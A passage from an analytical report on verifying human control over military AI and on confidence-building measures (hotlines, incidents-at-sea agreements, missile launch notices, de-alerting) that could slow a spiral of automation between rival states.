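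According to ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), non-nuclear states that favour disarmament argue that the security dilemma is worse because it is hard to check how far nuclear powers have adopted AI.

### Four ways to check

Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. Four methods could help a rival check these safeguards, but each would also reveal something to that rival.

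The simplest method is for state B to let state A's officers watch its exercises. They might see a drone unit find its targets and then wait for a captain to approve each attack. This would show that B has a procedure for human approval and people who know how to use it. But B might not follow the procedure in a war, and it might put its most careful unit on display.

A could guard against that by choosing which units to visit at short notice. If 10% of B's units had secretly stopped asking for approval, and visitors could always tell, 20 random visits would have an 88% chance of catching at least one, while five visits would have only a 41% chance. But the visitors would also learn how long the captain took to give approval. If it took 40 seconds, they would know how fast an attack had to be to succeed before the captain could respond.

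B could instead open its manuals, duty rosters and training records to inspection. Software leaves few physical traces, but people need desks, telephones, barracks and somebody to take over when they sleep. If B claims that officers carefully review every target, it must have enough officers to do so. A force that strikes 1,000 targets in 24 hours with one reviewer on duty can spend an average of at most 86 seconds on each. To spend ten minutes on each, it would need seven reviewers on duty at any time.

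If there are too few people to review decisions carefully, A can rule out careful review without seeing any software. Having enough people wouldn't prove that review is careful, because they might approve everything without looking. The staffing records would also be valuable to an enemy, who would learn which officers matter, where they work and when shifts change.

The third method is to keep a log that nobody can secretly alter. Whenever someone approves an attack, the system records the approval along with a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the data. Changing one letter of the record produces a completely different hash. If each entry also contains the previous entry's hash, changing an old entry would alter every later hash. B could send A the latest hash every day without revealing any of the entries. If a drone later attacked one of A's ships, B could show A the entries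 from that day, and A could check that they matched the hash it already had.

That would prove that B hadn't rewritten its log after the attack, but not that the log was true. A program could have entered the captain's approval, or the drone could have been connected to a second system that kept no log. Well-designed hashes would reveal almost nothing, but the log entries could reveal targets, tactics and reaction times. Logs would probably be most useful for settling arguments after an incident, but they would be of no use to a president with ten minutes to decide whether an attack is real.

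The last method is to build hardware that can't fire a weapon without a physical human action. A launch circuit might stay open until two officers turn keys that are too far apart for one person to reach both. An inspector could follow the wires and confirm that no computer can complete the circuit alone. This method comes closest to measuring neutrons, because the inspector checks an object rather than a setting.

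B could still add a wire after the inspector left, or replace the officers with two small motors. Tamper-evident seals and return visits would make this harder. The inspector would also learn where to cut the circuit to stop B from retaliating. And the method doesn't suit weapons that lose contact with their operators. A drone with a jammed link can't wait for somebody to turn a key, so it would have to return or crash.

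Nuclear missiles in silos may therefore be the best place to start with hardware. Rivals already know where the silos are, the crews already work in fixed places, and every nuclear power that has spoken about launch decisions says that a human must make them. Even there, inspectors could confirm that a person has to act, but not whether that person has time to doubt the computer.

### Enough openness, or too much

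These methods have the same problem. The information that would reassure a rival could also help it attack. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main reason states so seldom limit their weapons by agreement. Arms races are expensive, so two rivals would usually both be better off if they agreed to have fewer weapons. But each will agree only if it can monitor the other closely enough to catch cheating without being monitored so closely that its own security is endangered.

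A deal is possible only if some amount of openness would reassure one state without leaving the other too exposed. Suppose state A needs to inspect 30 of state B's 100 command posts before it trusts B, but B fears that A could cripple its forces after seeing more than ten. They could not reach a deal, even if both governments sincerely wanted one. If better seals allowed A to be just as confident after seeing eight posts, they could agree.

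Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three cases that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries: Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Iraq shows that a government can reasonably fear that inspections will threaten its survival, even if it has nothing illegal to hide. UN inspectors needed access to sensitive sites to confirm that Iraq had given up its banned weapons, but in 1999 American officials admitted that US spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams.

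A more hopeful example comes from 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile launchers and relied on satellites to check compliance. Each was already photographing the other's silos, so the agreement didn't require either to reveal much more. Satellites can't show whether a person must approve an attack, so verifying human control would need a different method.

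China defends its secrecy with a similar argument. Its delegate, explaining China's vote on another nuclear resolution in October 2025, said that openness should be voluntary and should take account of differences in the size of countries' nuclear forces, according to the United Nations transcript. A country with 20 launchers could lose its whole deterrent by revealing where they are, whereas one with 1,000 could reveal a few without that risk. Pakistan's complaint about different disclosure practices makes sense for the same reason.

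But that argument is mostly about how many weapons a country has and where they are. A country could show visitors a two-key switch in a building far from any missile without revealing where its launchers are. The visitors would then have to trust that the real launchers used the same switch, so this would prove less than showing them a real launcher.

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023) explain that two factors make this trade-off much harder for some technologies than for others. The first is how easily inspectors can distinguish military uses from civilian ones. If the two look alike, inspectors have to look more closely to detect cheating. The second is how widely the technology is integrated into a country's armed forces and economy. If it is widely used, close inspection exposes many things unrelated to the agreement. Agreements are hardest to reach when a technology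 is widely integrated and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart.

The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, but a country has only a few places to put them, and inspectors can watch those places constantly. Military AI looks much harder to distinguish from civilian AI, and much harder to monitor. The same software can sort photographs of crops or tanks, and armies are putting AI into logistics, intelligence, planning and weapons all at once.

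Vaynman and Volpe write about the line between civilian and military uses. The line between supervised and unsupervised weapons falls within military use and is probably even harder to see, because the same drone can operate either way. A narrow agreement on nuclear launch would avoid much of the integration problem, since launch systems are separate from most of the economy, but it would still have to deal with the secrecy.

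Fujimoto and Benz add further difficulties, drawing on work by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments led that of nuclear weapons. AI also improves so quickly that a system might be out of date before diplomats finish negotiating about it. A rule about human control over weapons would stay relevant longer than a rule about a particular kind of model.

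There may be ways to reveal less. For nuclear warhead inspections, scientists have designed detectors that hide their measurements and show only a green or red light. Cryptographers can prove that a program has a certain property without revealing the program. Such a proof might show that a program never sends a launch signal without first receiving a code from a human. It wouldn't show that B was running that program, or that B had no other.

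### When openness backfires

Openness can also make a rival more afraid, most obviously by showing that its fear was correct. In the assurance game, A automated only if it thought B was more likely than not to do so. If A puts that chance at 40%, it keeps people in charge. If B then opens its bases, there is a 60% chance that A finds humans in control and carries on as before, and a 40% chance that it finds they aren't and automates too. From that starting point, openness can only lead to more automation.

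If A starts at 60%, however, openness can only help, because A would have automated anyway. There is a 40% chance that A finds B's officers in charge and keeps its own in place. Whether openness slows a spiral therefore depends partly on how frightened the rival already is. A government whose rival is only slightly worried might be wise not to raise the subject.

A is better off knowing the truth in both cases. With the payoffs from the original example, knowing what B has done raises A's expected result from 2.4 to 2.8 if A starts at 40%, and from 1.8 to 2.2 if it starts at 60%. Keeping A ignorant to prevent automation would expose it to a risk that it doesn't know it is taking.

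Openness could also reveal a weakness that pushes a state to automate. A might assume that B's officers take one minute to approve an interception, until B holds an exercise to prove that humans control its weapons and A sees that approval takes four. If A then starts practising a three-minute attack, B has a good reason to take its officers out of the decision.

Something similar may have happened in 1961. In October, after satellites had disproved the missile gap, a senior American official, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States was far ahead. The following year, Nikita Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba. Many historians think he did so partly to make up for the weakness the Americans had exposed, though he also wanted to protect Cuba from invasion.

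Proposing inspections can also cause trouble if an honest state refuses them. In the earlier example, A sees a 30% chance that B has automated. Suppose A proposes inspections, which B would accept 60% of the time if its people were in control and 10% of the time if they weren't. If B accepts, A's estimate falls to 7%. If B refuses, it rises to 49%, even though B may only be protecting its codes. The more reasonable it is to refuse, the less A should conclude from a refusal, but frightened officials may not make that allowance.

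The best reply to these objections is that secrecy has similar drawbacks. A rival that can't see B's weapons may assume the worst, as Americans did when they believed in the missile gap.

B can also choose what to reveal. It could show visitors that a captain must approve each attack but run the exercise at half speed, so that they learn nothing useful about timing. It could release last year's staffing levels but not this year's. If approval is so slow that revealing it would put B at risk, B already has a serious problem, because the rival's spies may find out anyway.

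Openness can also change what B does, not only what A believes. If B knows that A will see its choice and copy it, B has only two outcomes to compare: both keep people in charge, or both automate. In the assurance game, B prefers the first, so it would keep its people in charge however much it had doubted A beforehand. This doesn't work if A would rather be the only one to automate, since A would then exploit B's restraint instead of copying it.

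Verification also fails if B can switch from human control to automation without A noticing. B's officers might be in charge when A inspects and gone an hour later. A would need to detect the switch in time to respond, or B would need to make it slow, for example by storing the parts that bypass human approval in a sealed warehouse several hours from the weapons. A could watch the warehouse without entering a command post. But B could no longer automate quickly, and a government that expects its communications to fail in the first hour of a war may not accept that.

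## Which exchanges of information and agreed procedures could slow the spiral?

Rivals that can't inspect each other's software can still agree on how their machines will behave in plain view and warn each other before doing something alarming. A confidence-building measure is an exchange of information or an agreed procedure meant to make rivals less likely to misread each other. Such measures usually don't remove any weapons, so governments give up much less than they would under arms control.

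American and Soviet officials agreed on several information exchanges and procedures during the Cold War, mostly because they feared starting a war by mistake. To slow a spiral of automation, a measure would have to weaken at least one of the steps that drive it: one state's belief that its rival has handed military decisions to machines, its sense that this puts it at a disadvantage, its decision to do the same, or the rival's response.

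### The hotline and its successors

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Moscow and Washington took hours to arrive, and Khrushchev announced over the radio that he would withdraw his missiles. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a direct line between their leaders. It began as a teleprinter link rather than a telephone, so each side could write in its own language and think before answering.

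On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty. American carrier aircraft took off to help it, and Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow where they were going and why. Soviet officers who saw the aircraft heading towards the fighting might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war. Nobody can know whether they would have thought so, so this is only modest evidence that the hotline prevented anything.

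If A's drones did something strange, B could use a hotline to ask whether anyone had ordered it, which could correct a mistaken belief about A's intentions. B could also ask whether A had taken people out of the loop, but B couldn't rely on the answer because A could easily lie. A hotline would be little help during a missile warning, because drafting, sending and translating a message could use up most of the ten minutes a president would have to decide how to respond.

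In November 2024 Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, said that a secure line between the Russian and American presidents existed but was not in use at the time. Between Washington and Beijing, the usual problem has been unanswered calls. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. According to CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), China seems to treat such links as a reward for less hostile behaviour, whereas Americans think they are most useful when relations are worst. Shugart (2024), in *Uncrewed but Confident*, adds that Chinese officials deliberately make American operations near China seem risky to discourage them. A government with that aim might not want a phone call that eases tensions.

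In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, according to the official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). About a week earlier, CNN had revealed how a chatbot's mistake nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* [What Exactly Did China and the US Discuss on AI?] (2026) points out the timing but notes that neither government has linked the two events. It also reports that the governments haven't settled who decides whether an incident is serious enough to report.

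The channel was still a plan on 10 November, when the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described it in a speech reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). It is for incidents involving the most advanced models, so it might not cover a patrol boat with ordinary navigation software. The two militaries also have a working group on crisis communication, which met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026).

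CATALINK, a project of the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, aims to build a communications system that leaders could still use after ordinary networks had failed. It would be most useful in the first hours of a war, when a government that had lost contact with its rival might assume the worst. Governments would probably hesitate to trust equipment that their rivals also had, and even a reliable line wouldn't ensure that anyone answered. To make an answer more likely, three of the institute's researchers recommend regular contact before a crisis, in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

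### Rules for ships that get too close

In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped each other and their aircraft flew mock attacks. On 25 May 1968, a Soviet bomber made several close passes of the American carrier Essex, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew. The two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on 25 May 1972.

FAS, an American group that tracks nuclear weapons, lists the agreement's main rules. The two navies' ships must avoid collisions, stay out of each other's formations and use recognised signals. Neither side may simulate attacks on the other, and each should normally give three to five days' notice of anything that could endanger ships or aircraft. Complaints go through naval attachés, and the two navies meet once a year to discuss them. The agreement does not limit the size of either navy.

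Within two years of the agreement, incidents fell from 100 a year to 40, according to Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*. In 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the Yom Kippur War without a serious incident. Relations were improving at the time, which might explain some of the drop. But in 1985, after several years of terrible relations, US navy secretary John Lehman said incidents were still "way down", so the rules probably made a real difference. Horowitz is more cautious, writing that the agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict "albeit mildly". It also didn't stop Soviet ships from deliberately bumping two American ones in the Black Sea in 1988.

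IncSea's annual reviews may have been as valuable as its rules. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, describes how the reviews continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In April 1980 the Americans complained of eight incidents, and the head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review. A Pentagon legal adviser replied that the review was the place to seek redress for violations, so the delegation flew to Moscow, though it offended its hosts by refusing the usual lavish entertainment.

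Both sides changed their behavior because of these meetings. Lehman said in 1983 that certain kinds of Soviet harassment had stopped after the Americans raised them, and that American pilots had changed how they approached Soviet bombers. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, a Soviet admiral admitted at a review in the mid-1980s that one of his pilots had broken the rules, and said the man would be punished. Such admissions are probably harder to make when the other navy has already put video of the incident online.

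The American and Russian navies held a review in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). Russia launched its full invasion of Ukraine nine months later, and it isn't clear whether the two navies have met since.

### The same idea for machines

In a 2021 report for CNAS, Horowitz and Scharre proposed an international agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems. Its rules would govern how a vessel behaves rather than how it is programmed. According to CNAS's 2024 report, outsiders can check a vessel's position, speed, lights and radio broadcasts, and sometimes whether it is armed. They can't readily check whether it is autonomous, what it would do if attacked, or how many others are nearby.

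An agreed minimum distance between rival vessels could reduce the pressure to automate. Suppose an uncrewed boat can travel at 40 knots, about 20 metres a second. If it follows a warship at 500 metres, the crew would have 25 seconds to stop it after it turned towards them. If the rules keep it 2 kilometres away, they would have 100 seconds, which might be enough for an officer to call a warning and decide whether to fire. This would weaken the second link, because requiring human approval would be less of a disadvantage. An attacker could ignore the rule, but the crew would be warned when the boat came closer than 2 kilometres.

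Existing rules for military encounters leave large gaps for uncrewed craft. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea, then hit it, and the drone was lost. Shugart, a retired submarine officer, says this would have violated the Incidents at Sea Agreement if the drone had carried a crew. He also thinks a 2014 memorandum on encounters between American and Chinese forces excludes uncrewed warships. Under the memorandum, commanders should not shine lasers at people, but it doesn't cover blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its controls.

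Shugart suggests extending these agreements to uncrewed craft, starting with a declaration by the United States alone if necessary. Later agreements could require a state to tell others when one of its vessels has "gone rogue".

Horowitz and Scharre also discuss a rule that autonomous vessels may fire only when fired upon. If every state programmed its vessels this way, none would shoot first. But no outsider could check the programming, and one mistaken shot could draw an automatic reply. They warn that a rule may not last long in wartime if it endangers those who obey it. By custom, a warship that stopped a merchant ship had to provide for the safety of its crew. Submarines that surfaced to do this were easy to attack, and during the First World War they began sinking ships without warning.

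A vessel could also use lights, paint or a radio signal to show how autonomous it is. But a state might falsely label its boats as human-controlled to make them seem harmless, or as autonomous to frighten people away. A signal for loss of control might be more useful. Ships that can't manoeuvre already show two red lights in a vertical line.

States could also keep autonomous systems out of certain places, such as demilitarised zones and airliner routes. Compliance is easier to check if the ban covers every uncrewed craft, since nobody has to work out which ones are autonomous. But the most dangerous places are often those that two countries claim, and a government that kept its drones out of one might seem to be giving up its claim.

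Pedrozo, who had advised the Pentagon during maritime talks with China, opposed even an ordinary incidents-at-sea agreement between the two countries, partly because much of the harassment came from civilian vessels, which a navy-to-navy agreement wouldn't cover. In 2009, for example, two Chinese cargo ships tried to snag the cable that the American surveillance ship Impeccable was towing. Uncrewed vessels make this problem worse, because outsiders may not know whether a navy or a contractor operates them. The two governments also disagree about whether foreign military ships may gather information within 200 nautical miles of China's coast, so they would disagree about who had caused an incident. Pedrozo also worried that an agreement would give China's navy undeserved prestige, but this is much less persuasive now that China's navy has more ships than the American navy.

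In February 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, called for confidence-building measures with the United States that would include military AI, and cited the 1972 agreement as an example. Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* argues that now is a good time for such measures, because the technology is already useful to armies but its future form can still be influenced. Yet few people have worked on the details. According to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, one participant at a CNAS workshop believed that the attendees had spent more hours on the subject that day than everyone combined had spent on it before.

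The best evidence against the proposal is that dangerous encounters between American and Chinese forces continued after the two countries signed agreements in 1998 and 2014. CNAS also tested its measures in a tabletop exercise, which suggested that they might do little in a full-blown crisis, when both sides might want to use drones aggressively to apply pressure without killing anyone. Using drones this way isn't necessarily bad. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike because he thought killing about 150 people would be disproportionate. An agreement that made drones harder to use this way could push governments towards piloted aircraft.

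### Notice of missile launches

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice includes the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warhead will land, and goes through dedicated centres in Washington and Moscow. If a radar detects a missile in the announced area on the announced date, the officers on duty have reason to think it is the planned launch. An attacker could disguise one missile as an announced test, but not several hundred.

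These notices reduce the fear of a strike. They could also weaken the case for automating, since a government that expects fewer alarming surprises has less need to react instantly. But they only work if they reach the radar operators. Norway's 1995 notice about its research rocket, which the 1988 agreement didn't cover, never reached them.

When Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, it said it would keep giving these notices. China is not a party to the notification agreement and has been more secretive about its missile tests, but it gave the United States some notice before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024.

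In June 2000 Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to go further by opening a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where American and Russian officers would work side by side and share data from their warning systems. A temporary centre in Colorado had done something similar around New Year 2000, when both governments worried that the date change would make their computers fail. The Moscow centre never opened. Officials argued about taxes and liability, and then relations got worse.

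There is therefore no direct evidence of how well the centre would have worked. During a false alarm like the one in 1983, an American officer in the same room could have said that nobody had launched anything, but he would have said the same during a real attack. The shared data would have been more convincing, especially if Russian officers had spent years comparing it with their own. The agencies that run the sensors are the most likely to oppose such a centre, because the data could reveal what their satellites can't see.

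### Tests and reviews at home

Governments could publish their policies on autonomous weapons and explain how they test them. Horowitz and Scharre compare this with how the United States handles legal reviews of weapons. It encourages other countries to conduct them but doesn't publish its own reviews of particular weapons. Governments could also agree on common testing standards. The United States and China plan to exchange methods for testing advanced AI models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

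If A knew that B tested its machines thoroughly, A would worry less that one of them might attack by mistake. But A might feel at a greater disadvantage, because good testing standards could turn the fast but bad machines that Robert Work worried about into fast and good ones. That would give A a stronger reason to automate. Horowitz and Scharre recognise this trade-off and don't claim to know which danger is worse.

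Unlike the other measures, a fail-safe review doesn't require a country to tell its rival anything. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* defines it as a comprehensive, independent and periodic review of whether nuclear systems are safe from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. It works on the third link because officials who want to delegate a decision to software would have to explain to outsiders how the software could fail.

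In the early 1990s, Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former American ambassador to the United Nations, led a review of this kind. As a result, the US Navy reportedly installed locks on its missile submarines, so that a crew needs a code from outside before it can launch. A new review would be harder. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, which may not be true of AI. Reviewers would also have to examine the intelligence-analysis and targeting software that shapes what a leader believes in a crisis. Nuclear commanders may not welcome outsiders who criticise their most secret procedures.

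### More time to decide

A state can also give its own leaders more time by taking missiles off high alert. It could, for example, remove a part that technicians would need a day to put back. A leader who received a false alarm then couldn't launch those missiles immediately, and the rival would have less reason to fear a surprise attack. Blair, the former launch officer, campaigned for such changes for years.

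The main objection to taking missiles off alert is that putting them back on alert could start a race. Suppose A and B each have 400 missiles that take 24 hours to prepare, and A starts three hours before B. For three hours, A could launch 400 missiles and B none. If B has no other nuclear weapons, it will want to start preparing as soon as it suspects A has started, and A knows this.

The race would be less dangerous if B also had submarines at sea, because B could still retaliate and A would gain little from those three hours. It would also be less dangerous if each side could prepare only ten missiles a day, since a three-hour lead would then be worth about one missile instead of 400. The objection therefore applies most strongly to countries whose only missiles are in silos and could all be ready at once.

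In September 1991 George H. W. Bush took American bombers off alert, along with 450 older missiles that were due for retirement. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, without waiting for a treaty. This precedent is encouraging, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the Cold War was ending and neither leader had to decide in a crisis whether to reverse those steps.

A president could instead stop relying on launch on warning but leave the missiles ready, so there would be no race to restore them. In 2013 Barack Obama told the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launching under attack, while keeping the ability to do it. This change could protect a country from its own false alarms, but it wouldn't reassure a rival much, because the rival would see the same missiles in the same silos. Supporters of launch on warning would object that the rival should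 never feel sure the silos are an easy target.

### A collision at sea

To see how an incidents agreement and a hotline might work together, suppose an autonomous patrol boat from state A is following a frigate from state B through waters that both claim. At 13:40 a fault cuts the boat's link to its operators and damages its steering. At 14:00, without an order from anyone in A, the boat hits the frigate's stern and injures three sailors.

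| Time | No agreement | Incidents agreement and working hotline |
|---|---|---|
| 13:40 | The frigate's crew notice nothing | The boat switches on its loss-of-control lights |
| 13:50 | A's operators try to reconnect and tell nobody | A's navy warns B's navy, which alerts the frigate |
| 14:00 | The boat hits the frigate and circles back. The captain thinks it is attacking again and sinks it | The frigate turns, but the boat still hits it. The captain moves away and holds fire |
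| 14:20 | A's commanders learn of the gunfire but not the collision, and think B fired without cause | A's duty officer says the boat is A's and explains how to stop its engine |
| 15:30 | Both sides send warships to the wreck | A's leader apologises over the hotline and names the unarmed ship that will collect the boat |
| 17:00 | B orders its ships to fire automatically at uncrewed boats within a kilometre | B keeps its officers in charge and asks for a special meeting of the two navies |

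In the version without an agreement, B delegates a decision at 17:00 because it believes that A's boats attack by themselves. A would soon learn of the order and might do the same. B could instead conclude that autonomous boats are unreliable and not worth copying, but its captains would still want protection from them.

A's warning at 13:50 is much better evidence that the collision was an accident than its apology at 15:30, because a warning beforehand would spoil a surprise attack. Suppose B initially thinks there is a 20% chance the collision was deliberate. If A would apologise after 95% of accidents and 80% of deliberate attacks, an apology alone would lower B's estimate only to about 17%. If A would send a warning before 80% of accidents but only 10% of attacks, a warning alone would lower the estimate to about 3%.

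An agreement could therefore also make things worse. If A had promised such warnings but didn't send one, perhaps because its operators hoped to fix the fault quietly, B's estimate would rise to 53%. A could also ram ships and falsely blame a malfunction. If the agreement required A to pay for any damage, and the navies counted malfunctions at their annual review, that excuse would soon become less useful.

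The better version depends on people answering quickly. The United States and China already had an agreement to consult each other about safety at sea when a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane in April 2001. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for 11 days. According to Pedrozo, the special meeting under the agreement took place five months after the collision.

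In this table, "strong" evidence would mean that a measure had clearly changed how rivals behaved. None of the measures has been shown to slow automation.

| Measure | Belief it could correct | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' hotline | Our rival ordered this | Moderate, from a few crises |
| CATALINK | Our rival has gone silent because it is attacking | None from use in a crisis |
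| Incidents at Sea Agreement | This close approach is the start of an attack | Fairly strong for American and Soviet ships |
| Autonomous incidents agreement | This malfunction was deliberate, or our crews are too slow | Weak, mostly by analogy with 1972 |
| Signals and off-limits areas | That uncrewed boat is about to attack | Weak |
| Notice of missile launches | This test is an attack | Moderate, from long use |
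| Joint Data Exchange Center | This false alarm is real | Almost none, since it never opened |
| Published policies and testing standards | Our rival's machines are untested | Weak, and may increase the fear of falling behind |
| Fail-safe reviews | Our own systems are safe enough to automate | Modest, from one American review |
| Taking missiles off alert | Our rival could strike at any minute | Modest, from 1991, but untested in a crisis |
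| Not relying on launch on warning | We must launch now or lose our missiles | Good arguments but no test in a crisis |
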